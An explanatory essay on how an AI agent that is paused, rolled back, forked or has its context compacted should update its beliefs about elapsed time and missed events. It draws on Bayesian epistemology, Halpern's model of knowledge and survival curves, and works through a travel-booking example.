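# How a paused and resumed AI agent should update its beliefs about elapsed time

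## What does an AI agent not know when it is resumed?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, such as searching a website or paying a bill, and reading the result. Its operator can pause it, save its state and resume it minutes or months later. The agent then has a record of its earlier work but may have no sign of how much time has passed. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists studied reasoners who lose track of time well before anyone built such agents, and most of the theory about how the agent should revise its beliefs comes from them.

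Suppose an agent is arranging a trip to Lisbon for a customer. On Monday morning it books a hotel room that the customer can cancel for free until Tuesday evening. It finds a flight, and the airline agrees to hold the fare for two hours. The agent sends the payment and writes in its notes that it is waiting for the bank's reply. At that moment the operator pauses the agent, and later resumes it with its notes intact but no clock.

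A resumed agent does not know how long it was paused. If it was booking a flight, the airline is still holding the fare after five minutes, but after three days the hold has lapsed, free cancellation has ended, and the flight may have left. Even if the agent knew the elapsed time, it would not know what had changed, because three days can pass without any relevant event, and a customer can lose patience and book the trip herself within five minutes. The agent also cannot tell whether the operator started another copy from the same saved notes. A second copy would have the same line about a payment awaiting a reply, and might be about to send the money again.

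The agent can learn one of these things without learning the others. A clock would show how long the pause lasted but not what happened at the bank. The customer's account would show whether the payment went through, but another copy of the agent could still be about to repeat it.

Stops like this are routine. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a study of five software frameworks for running agents, names human approval, a crash and preemption (another job taking over the computer) as ordinary reasons for one. A stop can last any length of time. When an agent built on the LangGraph framework needs outside input, the framework saves its state and waits indefinitely, according to documentation from its maker, LangChain. Even a plain chat has pauses, because the model computes nothing between messages. The software around it, usually called the harness, sends the whole history again with each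 new message. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, gives the example of a user who goes to a café for two hours and then types another message; as far as the agent can tell, no time has passed.

### Pause, rollback, fork and compaction

A checkpoint is a stored copy of an agent's state from which someone can start it again. What the agent doesn't know when it is resumed depends on what people did with the checkpoint. The table also includes context compaction, which need not involve a checkpoint. In compaction, the harness replaces the record of a long task with a summary when the record is about to exceed what the model can read at once.

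| Interruption | The agent's idea of the time | Its memory | Is it the only copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and resumption: the operator stops the agent and later starts it from the stored state | Stuck at the moment of the stop | Complete | Yes, unless someone also started the checkpoint elsewhere |
| Rollback: the operator restores an earlier checkpoint | Set back to the moment of the checkpoint | Lacks everything the agent did since | Usually, though it has already acted in ways it has no record of |
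| Fork: the operator starts two or more copies from one checkpoint | Stuck at the moment of the checkpoint, in every copy | Complete up to the checkpoint, in every copy | No |
| Context compaction: the harness puts a summary in place of the full record | Little changed, unless the summary drops the dates | Thinner, with some details gone for good | No change |

*Machine Suspend and Resume* (kcmartin, 2025) describes how the hosting company Fly.io saves a machine's memory, processor state and open files to storage and later restores them, so that the machine continues from where it left off. After it resumes, its clock can lag by a few seconds until it synchronizes with the network. Its old connections still appear open, although the databases at the other end may have closed them long ago. Even when the system clock is correct, an agent on that machine can still lack the current time, because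 its language model has no access to the clock reading until the harness puts it into the text the model receives.

Coding agents commonly support rollback. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a checkpoint at every user prompt, and the user can rewind to an earlier one. Rewinding does not reverse what has happened outside the agent. As *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "Rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update." *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the Lisbon trip: an agent buys a laptop for a school, authorizes payment to one supplier, and then returns to a checkpoint from before the school's approval to compare a second supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment.

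The opposite mismatch can also occur. If the operator restores the files but not the conversation, the agent's record describes effects that no longer exist. For this reason, the system that Guo and colleagues built adds to the agent's next input a description of the restored state and of how earlier attempts from that state ended. An agent therefore need not lose all knowledge of what it did before a rollback, if the designers arrange to give some of it back afterwards.

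A fork is harder for an agent to detect. Anthropic's developer guide *Work with sessions* describes forking as copying a conversation's history into a new session while leaving the original unchanged, so the developer can continue either one. Both sessions can work on the same real files, so each may find edits that it did not make. An agent cannot detect a fork by examining its memory, because the other copy has the same memory. A serial number inside the checkpoint doesn't help either. AWS's *Working with snapshots* warns that machines started from the same image share any "unique" identifier that the software generated before the snapshot.

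The evidence has to come from outside the stored state, so some virtualization software gives each virtual machine a generation number that the machine can read but does not carry in its own memory. According to *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), Microsoft changes the number when a machine is restored, cloned or recovered from a backup, but not when it is paused, resumed or rebooted. A new number therefore shows only that copies may exist. The paper argues that a machine restored once from a snapshot is for practical purposes the same machine, as long as the system can rule out clones. Inspecting the machine cannot rule them out, because whether clones exist depends on what people do with the snapshot.

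Compaction leaves an agent with a summary of its past that it may misread. Waites set up a compaction program so that a single message would trigger it, and the logs confirmed that it ran. When asked whether it had experienced compaction, the agent said no. It agreed that its context contained a summary, but took it for a briefing that the system had supplied at the start of the conversation. To recognize the change, the agent would have had to remember having no summary, and compaction had removed that memory. When Waites added one line giving the number of compactions so far, the same model with the same prompts answered correctly. This is one demonstration with one agent, but it is fairly clear that the agent erred because nothing in its context said that compaction had happened.

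### Credence and self-locating belief

Describing how an agent should revise its beliefs requires a measure of their strength. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so a credence of 0.8 in rain means 80% confidence that it will rain. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for changing credences, the new credence in a claim equals the old credence in it conditional on the evidence gained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. The agent first sets its credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1.

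Suppose the travel agent has credence 0.6 that the bank paid the quoted fare, 0.2 that it paid a higher fare, and 0.2 that it refused to pay. The agent then learns only that the bank paid something. Its credence in refusal drops to zero and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25, so the quoted fare is still three times as probable as the higher one. Conditionalization always preserves the ratios among possibilities that the evidence does not rule out. The rationale is that evidence which fits two possibilities equally well gives no reason to favor either.

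What the bank did is an ordinary fact about the world. The agent also lacks knowledge of another kind, which philosophers usually introduce with a story by John Perry, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". No description of the shopper can replace the "I". Even believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have stopped him if he had forgotten that he was John Perry.

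A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. Perry's second case is closer to the travel agent's. A professor who knows that a meeting begins at noon sits in his office as noon arrives, then gets up. He gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now, though he has learned nothing new about the schedule. Similarly, the resumed agent can have the full timetable, including the minute of Thursday's departure, without knowing whether Thursday has come.

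The philosopher David Lewis proposed that beliefs of both kinds concern centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world together with a time and an individual in it. The travel agent can be uncertain about all three. It does not know what the bank did or whether a second copy exists, which are facts about the world, and it does not know what time it is now. If there are two copies, each may also not know which copy it is. Lewis imagined an extreme version of this last uncertainty, in which two gods know every fact about their world, including that one throws manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Two copies of the travel agent could be in the same position after reading a complete log of the fork, if nothing in the log showed each copy which one it was.

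### Halpern's model

Joseph Halpern and other computer scientists developed a model of knowledge in computing systems that makes these distinctions exact. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) applies it to a puzzle about a sleeper who cannot tell which of her possible awakenings she is in. The model's definitions suit an AI agent just as well.

At each moment an agent has a local state, which holds all the information to which it has access. For the travel agent this is roughly the text that the harness gives the model. The environment has a state too, which covers everything else that matters, such as the date and the bank's decision. A run assigns to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on the states of the environment and of all the agents, so that one run is one complete possible history. A point is a pair (r, m), meaning run r at time m. Write rᵢ(m) for the local state of agent i at that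 point. The agent's information set there contains every point at which its local state is the same:

Kᵢ(r, m) = { (r′, m′) : r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m) }

The agent knows something if it is true at every point in this set. Knowledge in this sense depends only on which possibilities the agent's state rules out, and requires no assumption about what goes on inside the model.

In the travel agent example, time is counted in hours from the stop. State *a* is the agent's notes as they stood on Monday, ending with the unanswered payment. State *b* is the same notes with a resumption notice added by the harness. In the run called short, the operator resumes the agent at hour 1, and in the run called long, at hour 72. The state stays at *a* during storage and changes to *b* on resumption. The information set then contains two points, (short, 1) and (long, 72). The agent knows that it sent a payment, since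 that is true at both points, but it does not know the time, which differs between them.

Without the added line, the agent could not tell that it had been interrupted. Its state on resumption would still be *a*, and its information set would contain every hour of both runs from the stop onward, including the moment of the stop. The line also changes how many points each history contributes to that set, which will matter for probabilities. With the line, each history contributes one point, so learning the time would tell the agent which history is real. A single history contributes many points if the line is missing, so an agent that knew the whole history could still be ignorant of the hour.

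Synchrony is the condition that an agent always knows what time it is. In the model this means that any two points in the same information set have the same time. One of Halpern's examples shows how little it can take. Bob learns nothing during the first round of a coin-tossing game, so his state would be the same at time 0 and time 1. Halpern adds the word "tick" to Bob's state at time 1, and Bob can then tell the two apart. A timestamp in the resumption message would do this for the travel agent, and would reduce its information set on resumption to a single point. (Synchrony would still fail, strictly, for the hours in storage, when the state stands still, but the agent makes no decisions then.)

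An agent has perfect recall if its present state preserves everything it has learned. Halpern defines this formally using the list of local states the agent has gone through, leaving out immediate repetitions. The agent has perfect recall if, within each of its information sets, this list is the same at every point. The travel agent meets this condition. At hour 1 of the short run, the list is *a*, *b*. At hour 72 of the long run, the agent has been in state *a* for 72 hours, but the repetitions are left out, so the list is again *a*, *b*.

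An agent can remember everything and still not know that time has passed. Halpern illustrates this with a variant of the sleeper's puzzle that involves no drug or memory loss. One or two rounds go by, depending on a coin toss. Halpern writes, "The agent does not forget; she is simply unaware of the time passing." In a clean pause, the agent likewise keeps its memories but loses synchrony, meaning it no longer knows what time it is.

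Rollback damages both. In a third run, the agent resumes and completes the booking (state *c*), and then its operator restores the Monday checkpoint and starts it again with the same announcement. The agent is back in state *b*, but the list is now *a*, *b*, *c*, *b*. Two different pasts now lead to the same state, so perfect recall fails. It fails for the whole system of runs, because an agent whose operator sometimes rolls it back without leaving a mark is also in state *b* after a clean pause, and cannot tell from that state whether it was paused or rolled back. Compaction has a similar effect whenever two different conversations would produce the same summary.

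The model needs an addition to handle forks, after which an agent may be unsure which copy it is. Halpern compares points to Lewis's centered worlds, but a point includes only a run and a time, while a centered world also designates an individual. If points also designated an individual, the agent's information set could contain the same moment of the same run twice, once for each copy.

If an agent has both synchrony and perfect recall, any history it considers possible now is one it also considered possible a step earlier. This is because its state must change at every step, or it would lose track of the time, and its present state determines the full list of earlier ones. So if two runs give it the same state at time m + 1, they also gave it the same state at time m. For such an agent, learning can only rule out histories. The travel agent has perfect recall after a clean pause, but without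 a clock it does not have synchrony, so this proof, which needs both, does not apply to it.

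## Why can it not simply carry on with its old beliefs?

At 3 pm on 1 June the travel agent reads a clock and becomes certain that it is now 3 pm. An hour later that belief is false, but an agent that changes its credences only by conditionalization can never give it up. Suppose its credence in a claim A is 1. Then for any evidence E that it considered possible,

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1

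If the agent later saw a clock reading 4 pm, it would have to conclude that the clock was wrong. Starting with a little doubt doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with credence 0.999 that it is 3 pm could accept the second reading only by concluding that the first clock was wrong and that it had been 4 pm all along.

Conditionalization is a rule for learning more about a situation that stays the same. In *How to change one's mind* (2008), Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes this from adjusting beliefs because the situation has changed. The two normally happen together, and a running program with a clock adjusts its beliefs in small steps. A resumed agent has to adjust all at once, without knowing how large the adjustment should be.

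### Three repairs

To compare the proposed repairs, suppose the agent's notes list ten earlier pauses, seven that lasted an hour and three that lasted a month. At 3 pm on 1 June, just before the next pause, the agent has credence 0.7 that the pause will last an hour and 0.3 that it will last a month. The operator later resumes the agent with a notice that gives no date.

Schwarz, in *Changing minds in a changing world* (2012), adds a step before conditioning. Each possibility that the agent considers includes a time, and the agent first moves that time forward to the next moment at which it receives information. Let s(w, t) be the next such moment after t in history w. The shifted credence Cr⁺ and the new credence are then

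Cr⁺(w, s(w, t)) = Cr(w, t)

Cr_new(H) = Cr⁺(H | E)

The agent next receives information at 4 pm on 1 June if the pause is short, and at 3 pm on 1 July if it is long. Shifting therefore puts credence 0.7 on the first time and 0.3 on the second, and the agent's credence that it is still 3 pm on 1 June drops from 1 to 0. The agent then conditions on the resumption notice, which leaves these credences unchanged because it would have received the notice in either case. If it then finds that the airline's two-hour hold has lapsed, conditioning on that rules out the short pause and leaves the agent certain that it is July.

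Other versions of this repair take the size of the shift from how much time seems to have passed. If P(i) is the probability that the agent assigns on resumption to an interval of length i, the shifted credence is

Cr⁺(w, t) = Σᵢ P(i) · Cr(w, t − i)

Schwarz's post *Belief update* (2016) gives a counterexample. A patient about to enter a coma is 90% confident that doctors will wake her after a week and 10% confident that they will wake her after a day. She knows that either way it will feel like a day or two. When she wakes, her sense of time gives a probability of 90% to one day and 1% to a week. If she shifts her old beliefs by that sense of time, one day gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and one week gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. After discarding the cases in which she would still be unconscious, she is about 91% confident that only a day has passed. But she expected this feeling either way, so she should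 still be 90% confident that a week has passed. A resumed AI agent could easily make the same mistake, because its notes break off in the middle of a task and read as if it had just written the last line.

A second repair dispenses with the old credences. The agent has one fixed prior, which Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, calls a hypothetical prior, or hp. At every moment it conditions this prior on its total present evidence:

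Cr_t(H) = hp(H | E_t)

The agent does not need to shift its old beliefs here. At 3 pm its evidence included a current clock reading. On resumption, that reading is an old entry in its notes, followed by a resumption notice. If, under the agent's prior, a record of seven short pauses and three long ones supports the same predictions as before, its credences are again 0.7 for a short pause and 0.3 for a long one.

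A language model resembles this picture, though its judgments aren't guaranteed to follow the laws of probability. Its weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed between calls, and its only evidence about the task is the text from the harness. Such an agent keeps an earlier credence only if something in that text preserves it.

Michael Titelbaum keeps ordinary conditionalization, but applies it to eternal sentences, whose truth does not vary with time. The agent replaces each tensed sentence with an eternal one that it is certain has the same truth value. If a star marks these stand-ins, the rule in a simple case is

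Cr_new(H) = Cr_old(H* | E*)

The resumed agent could replace "now" with "the moment when I first read a notice after the stop on 1 June". "It is now July" then becomes "I first read that notice in July". The agent gave this sentence credence 0.3 before the pause and can still give it 0.3. This method works only if the description certainly picks out the present moment. If the operator may have rolled the agent back, the agent could unknowingly be reading the notice for the second time, so "the moment when I first read a notice" might not be now.

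So all three repairs give the same answer after a clean pause, but they can differ when the agent loses evidence. If compaction deletes the list of earlier pauses, for example, the agent should still be 70% confident under the shifting rule that the pause was short, but under the fixed prior it no longer has the evidence that supported that figure.

Schwarz, in *Dynamic rationality* (2025), reports that the shifting rule has the traditional virtues of conditionalization. Under the usual idealized conditions, it is the only rule that maximizes expected accuracy, and only agents who follow it are safe from any series of bets that guarantees a loss. Schwarz says Meacham arrived at the same rule in 2010, but doubts that anyone was convinced, because most philosophers Schwarz has talked to reject the idea that past beliefs directly constrain present ones.

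### Memories as evidence

Hedden defends that rejection in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. In Hedden's view, what she ought to believe depends only on her mental state at that moment, and she should treat her beliefs about what she thought at other times like her beliefs about what other people think. Sarah Moss calls a closely related view time-slice epistemology. On these views, memories still matter as part of the present evidence, but the agent has to weigh them as it would a colleague's report and need not keep believing something merely because it once did.

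Hedden takes an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveler will reach Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she comes by the sea, then when she arrives they replace her memory of the journey with a memory of the mountains. Otherwise they leave her memory alone. If she takes the mountain road, she is certain of her route while she travels. Once inside, though, she has a memory that she would have had on either route, so Hedden argues that her credence that she came by the mountains should drop to 1/2. Conditionalization would keep it at 1, because she has learned nothing new about the route.

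An agent that knows someone may have edited its notes is in a similar position. The line "payment sent" is good evidence of a payment only if it probably wouldn't be there without one.

The best-known argument against abandoning conditionalization is that an agent who does so can be led to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In Hedden's version, an agent has credence 0.5 in E and credence 0.75 in H given E, but would have only 0.65 in H after learning E. A bookmaker first offers two bets. The first wins the agent $25 if E and H are both true and loses it $75 if E is true and H is false. The second is an even $5 bet on E. If E turns out to be true, the bookmaker offers a third bet, which loses the agent $35 if H is true and wins it $65 if H is false. Each bet looks fair to the agent when it is offered, so a one-cent bonus is enough to make it accept, and it loses $5 on the bets whatever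 happens.

Hedden denies that such an agent is irrational. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people can each act sensibly and still end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and Hedden thinks an agent's earlier and later selves are in the same situation. Hedden instead explains why beliefs are usually stable by claiming that a given body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. If an agent always has the credences its evidence supports, and it never loses evidence, its credences will change as conditionalization requires.

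Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, objects that rules about single moments cannot explain how an agent carries out lasting projects. Suppose a creature were stitched together from one-second segments of many rational agents, in random order. Each segment could be coherent, but the creature could not finish a meal or a sentence, and nobody would regard it as a rational agent. In a simpler example, someone who watches two apples go into an empty box and one come out should believe that one apple is left. Schwarz argues that this answer depends on an assumption about how her later state should relate to what she saw earlier.

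A time-slice theorist can reply that the answer depends on whether she remembers the two apples, and that forgetting is not irrational. Schwarz agrees that forgetting can be sensible for reasoners with limited memory, but holds that an ideal reasoner would never lose information. Schwarz also thinks the opposing view misunderstands conditionalization, which is a standard for the process that turns one state of belief into the next. It doesn't require the later agent to look up its old credences and choose to adopt them.

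The objection about lasting projects also applies to the travel agent. Suppose it found two equally good hotels and booked one. Each time the operator resumes it, its evidence still supports both hotels equally. A time-slice theorist can say that the agent should keep the booking because changing it would take effort, and usually that will be reason enough. But on this account the earlier decision is not itself a reason to keep the booking, so the agent would have no reason to keep it if switching took no effort.

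Designers can accept Schwarz's point without settling the dispute, because they decide what the agent's notes preserve. If the notes record the agent's decisions and the reasons for them, even a time-slice theorist can agree that the agent has evidence for continuing.

### When conditioning still works

Part of the old rule still holds if the agent considers only whole histories. Halpern calls an event run-based if it includes either all or none of the points in each run. "The pause lasts a month" is run-based, but "it is now July" is not.

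Fix an agent i and a run r, and let Prₘ(U) be the agent's credence at time m in a run-based event U. Let K⁻ be the set of points one step before those in K. Halpern's Theorem 4.1 covers agents with both synchrony and perfect recall:

Prₘ₊₁(U) = Prₘ(U | Kᵢ(r, m + 1)⁻)

The agent's next credence in U is its present credence in U, conditional on the points immediately before the ones it will consider possible next. This is ordinary conditioning, because such an agent can only rule histories out.

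The theorem fails without perfect recall. An agent that sees a coin land heads and then forgets the result goes from credence 1 in heads to 1/2, which conditioning cannot produce. Without synchrony, the formula can fail even if the agent forgets nothing. In the pause example, suppose resumption is now at hour 1 in the short run and hour 720 in the long run. At hour 1 of the long run the agent is still in storage, so its information set contains hour 0 of the short run and hours 0 to 719 of the long run. Moving each point back an hour eliminates the short run, because the model has no time before hour 0. Conditioning on the remaining points would make the agent certain of a long pause, though it has learned nothing.

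Theorem 4.2 corrects this by using a different set:

L = { (r′, k) ∈ Kᵢ(r, m) : (r′, m′) ∈ Kᵢ(r, m + 1) for some m′ }

Prₘ₊₁(U) = Prₘ(U | L)

L contains the points the agent previously considered possible that lie on runs it still considers possible. The theorem requires perfect recall but not synchrony. In the example, L includes points from both runs at every step up to and including the resumption, so the credences stay at 0.7 and 0.3, as they do under Schwarz's rule.

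Theorem 4.2 also assumes a method of assigning credences that Halpern developed with Mark Tuttle, in which a run keeps the same weight however many of its points the agent cannot tell apart. Halpern contrasts this with a method based on an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a run counts once for each of those points. In Halpern's variant of the sleeper's puzzle, where one or two rounds pass unnoticed, the Halpern–Tuttle method keeps the agent's credence in heads at 1/2. Under the Elga-based method, heads contributes one point and tails two, so the credence drops to 1/3 even though the agent has learned nothing unexpected and conditioning on L would have left it at 1/2.

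### The prisoner with two clocks

Before a pause, an agent can also ask whether to trust what it will believe afterwards. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle links expected future credences to present ones. If P₀ is an agent's credence now and P₁ its credence at a later time, then

P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n

According to one principle, someone who is sure that she will be 80% confident of H tomorrow should be 80% confident of it today. Hedden describes two exceptions. Someone who expects to overestimate her driving ability after drinking should not share that confidence beforehand. And someone eating cereal should not doubt what is in the bowl just because she will have forgotten this breakfast in ten years. Several philosophers therefore restrict the principle to cases where the agent expects to be rational and to have lost no evidence. In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009)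 defends a qualified version of the principle and treats violations as a sign of self-doubt, which need not be incoherent.

John Collins devised a case in which the agent forgets nothing and reasons well, and Arntzenius published it in 2003. A prisoner has two clocks that run at the right speed. At the start, clock A reads 6 pm and clock B reads 7 pm. He knows that one of them is right, and gives each credence 1/2. He also knows that a fair coin has been tossed, and that the light will go out at midnight if it landed heads and stay on if it landed tails. This gives four possible runs, each with probability 1/4. The table shows what happens in each when A reads 11:30 and B reads 12:30.

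| Run | Accurate clock | Coin | True time | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | A | Heads | 11:30 pm | On |
| r₂ | A | Tails | 11:30 pm | On |
| r₃ | B | Heads | 12:30 am | Off |
| r₄ | B | Tails | 12:30 am | On |

If the light is on, the prisoner can rule out only r₃. Of the three remaining runs, which are equally probable, only r₁ has heads, so his credence in heads is (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. His credence that B is accurate is also 1/3, since B is accurate only in r₄.

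Arntzenius considers what the prisoner will believe when the true time is 11:30. If A is accurate, the clocks will read 11:30 and 12:30, and his credence in heads will be 1/3. If B is accurate, they will read 10:30 and 11:30. The light would then be on whichever way the coin landed, so his credence will still be 1/2. He can therefore foresee that his credence in heads at 11:30 will average 5/12, although it is 1/2 now.

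If the prisoner has credence 1/3 at 11:30 that clock B is accurate, then clock A must be the accurate one. So his present credence that B is accurate, given that he will have that later credence, is 0, but Reflection requires it to be 1/3. Arntzenius concludes that the prisoner should distrust his later beliefs.

Halpern replies that the prisoner should trust every later belief that he can identify when he has it. He will know when the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30, but he will not know when it is really 11:30. Halpern says that *Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2004) made essentially the same point.

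Halpern supports the reply with a variant in which clock A always shows the true time, and the prisoner is unsure only which clock the jailer uses to tell when it is midnight. The probabilities are the same, but the prisoner now knows the time. When A reads 11:30, the light will be on with probability 3/4, and his credence in heads will then be 1/3. It will be off with probability 1/4, and his credence will then be 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which is his credence at the start. The same calculation works in the original case if the prisoner asks what he will believe when clock A reads 11:30, whatever the true time. Halpern's reply is convincing because Reflection fails only when the later belief is described using a time that the prisoner cannot recognize. Similarly, the travel agent can defer in advance to the credences it will have when it reads the resumption notice, but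 not to those it will have at 4 pm.

This defense depends on perfect recall, which an agent can lose in a rollback. Under the Halfer Rule, an agent's credences about whole histories respond only to the part of its evidence that concerns whole histories. Conitzer (2016) criticizes this rule for severe violations of Reflection. For example, suppose the operator tosses two fair coins, shows the agent the first on Monday, restores the checkpoint, and shows it the second on Tuesday. The agent knows this plan but not which day it is. Before it sees a coin, its credence that the two match is 1/2. If it then sees heads, it can rule out only the history with two tails. The coins match in one of the three remaining histories, which are equally probable, so its credence in a match drops to 1/3. By the same reasoning, it also drops to 1/3 if the agent sees tails.

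The Halpern–Tuttle method also gives 1/3 here, and Theorem 4.2 does not apply because the agent lacks perfect recall. Elga's method counts two moments of seeing heads in the history with two heads and one in each mixed history, so the credence in a match stays at 1/2. It therefore satisfies Reflection in this rollback, although it violated conditioning in the example with one round or two.

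## How should it estimate the length of the pause and what it missed?

After a clean pause, the repaired rules leave the travel agent with credence 0.7 that the pause lasted an hour and 0.3 that it lasted a month, because those were its credences beforehand. The rules don't specify where such numbers should come from, or what the agent should now believe about its hotel booking.

The agent can treat the length of the pause, T, as an unknown quantity. It starts with a prior, which is its credence in each length before it looks for clues. Each clue has a likelihood, which is the probability of finding that clue if the pause had a given length. Conditioning on the clue then gives

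P(T = t | clue) ∝ P(T = t) × P(clue | T = t)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent still has to rescale the results.

The agent can base its prior on the log of earlier pauses, seven of which lasted an hour and three a month. It can refine this prior if it knows why it stopped. Suppose four of the ten pauses were waits for someone's approval, and three of those four lasted a month, while all the others lasted an hour. If the agent's notes show that it stopped to wait for approval, its prior probability of a month-long pause should be closer to 3/4 than 3/10, though four cases is a small sample. The calculations below assume that the agent doesn't know why it stopped.

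A log of ten pauses cannot rule out a length that has not occurred yet. If the agent gives every other length a prior of exactly 0 and then finds a file dated two years later, the file is impossible under both of the lengths it allows, and the formula can't give an answer. *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (Cignarale and Kuznets, 2023) studies reasoners whose background assumptions conflict with what they observe. In its example, two people each hold a natural number and know that the numbers are consecutive. The one who holds 1 announces that he knows the other number. This confuses the one who holds 2, because she counts 0 as a natural number and expected him to be unsure whether hers was 0 or 2. She resolves the conflict by realizing that he starts counting at 1. Such conflicts can usually be resolved in several ways, and the travel agent would have to decide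 whether to give up its list of pause lengths or its trust in the file's date.

It is easier to leave room for unfamiliar lengths in advance. One simple method adds one imaginary pause to each category, including "some other length", so counts of 7, 3 and 0 become 8, 4 and 1. The agent's prior for an unfamiliar length is then 1/13, or about 0.08. For simplicity, the examples here still use 0.7 and 0.3.

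### What the clues are worth

A clue helps the agent estimate the length of a pause only if it is more likely after pauses of some lengths than others. A notice that reads "resuming task" after every pause doesn't help. But suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to a month-long pause and 0.7 to an hour-long one, and the operator then tells it that it was away for a month. If operators send this message after 90% of month-long pauses and, by mistake, after 1% of hour-long ones, the message is 90 times as likely after a month-long pause, so the agent should raise its probability of a month-long pause to about 0.97.

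How much the agent should trust an operator's statement therefore depends on how the operator produces it. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's Claude apps give the model the current date at the start of every conversation, but its programming interface does not. A date supplied only at the start shows when the conversation began, so if someone returns a month later, the agent may still be reading the old date.

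File dates and messages mostly set a minimum for the length of the pause. If a file is genuinely dated 20 June, the pause can't have ended on 1 June, but the file could have been there for any length of time. A customer's message complaining of two weeks' silence shows that at least two weeks have passed. The absence of new files or messages suggests a short pause, but only to the extent that someone would have written them during a long one.

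The agent can multiply the likelihoods of several clues only if the clues are independent given the length of the pause. If the same faulty clock stamped two files, the agent should count their timestamps as one clue.

A signed clock reading can settle the length of the pause almost completely. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies an experimental protocol for machines that may have no estimate of the time. Getting the time over a typical secure internet connection is circular, because the machine needs the time to check whether the connection's certificate has expired. The machine instead starts with a list of servers and their long-term public keys. It sends a server a nonce, a random number meant for a single use, and the server returns a signed reply that depends on the nonce and contains the time and a margin of error in seconds. Nobody could have prepared that reply before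 seeing the nonce, so it cannot be an old reading sent again. A server can still give a false time, but a machine that queries several servers in a chain can prove that their answers conflict.

An agent has to choose its nonce after it resumes. If the nonce was already in the checkpoint, a server could have answered it at any time during the pause, so the reply would give only a lower bound on the current time.

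### How stored facts lose reliability

Even a perfect clock would leave the agent unsure whether its hotel booking still stands. If a fact lapses at a constant rate λ, it survives a pause of length t with probability

P(survives | T = t) = exp(−λt)

Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give this as a classical example of a survival function, which measures how strongly a fact tends to persist. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes software for long-running agents, uses the same curve for stored facts. By default, an agent's confidence in a fact halves every 30 days, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.023 a day. The software leaves the stored score unchanged and applies the decay only when it reads the fact, so nothing has to run during a pause, but it does need to know the fact's age.

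An agent that is unsure of t has to average the survival probability over the possible lengths. Suppose the booking lapses at a rate of 0.1 a day, and that the long pause is 30 days. Then

P(survives) = 0.7 × exp(−0.1 × 1/24) + 0.3 × exp(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 0.71

Using the mean pause of about 9.03 days instead would give exp(−0.903), or about 0.41, which is far too low. No pause in this example lasts nine days. Most last an hour, and the booking almost always survives those. Under exponential decay, using the mean always underestimates the chance of survival. The survival curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so a few very long pauses raise the mean a great deal but can lower the overall chance of survival only to a limited extent. The mean is fine for quantities that grow in proportion to time. If four emails arrive each day, the expected number of missed emails is 4 × 9.03, or about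 36, although the actual number will be close to either 0 or 120.

The full set of probabilities also shows what the agent learns when it looks at the booking.

| | Pause of one hour | Pause of 30 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking survives | 0.697 | 0.015 | 0.712 |
| Booking lapses | 0.003 | 0.285 | 0.288 |
| Total | 0.700 | 0.300 | 1.000 |

The agent can use the booking to judge roughly how long it was paused. If the booking has lapsed, the agent's credence in the long pause rises from 0.3 to 0.285 / 0.288, or about 0.99. If the booking is intact, that credence drops to about 0.02.

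Checking one fact also tells the agent about the rest of its notes, because the result is evidence about how long the pause was. Suppose a second booking has the same lapse rate as the first, and the two lapse independently for a given pause length. Before any check, each has a 71% chance of having survived. If the agent finds that the first has lapsed, the second's chance falls to 6%, and if the first is intact, it rises to 98%. An agent that lowered its confidence in each fact separately would miss this, because it would ignore that both bookings went through the same pause.

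Facts can also depend on each other through their content. *PACMI* (2026) recommends that when one stored memory becomes invalid, an agent re-evaluate related ones, such as restaurant suggestions and assumptions about commuting. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later observation can invalidate a memory without explicitly contradicting it. For example, if the customer mentions her new job in Oslo, the agent's note of her departure airport is probably out of date.

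### When the rate is not constant

A constant rate is often unrealistic. The two-hour hold on the airfare survives with certainty for two hours and then ends, so the agent's credence that the hold is still in force is simply its credence that the pause was shorter than the time remaining. For less definite cases, Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026), in *PreSIST*, estimate how long objects will stay where a robot last saw them. Their example is a car, which will probably move within seconds if it is at a traffic light but may stay for hours in a parking space. They have a model that handles images and text describe the scene, and then obtain two estimates: the time q₂₅ by which a quarter of comparable objects would have moved, and the time q₇₅ by which three quarters would have. These two numbers determine a Weibull curve,

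S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

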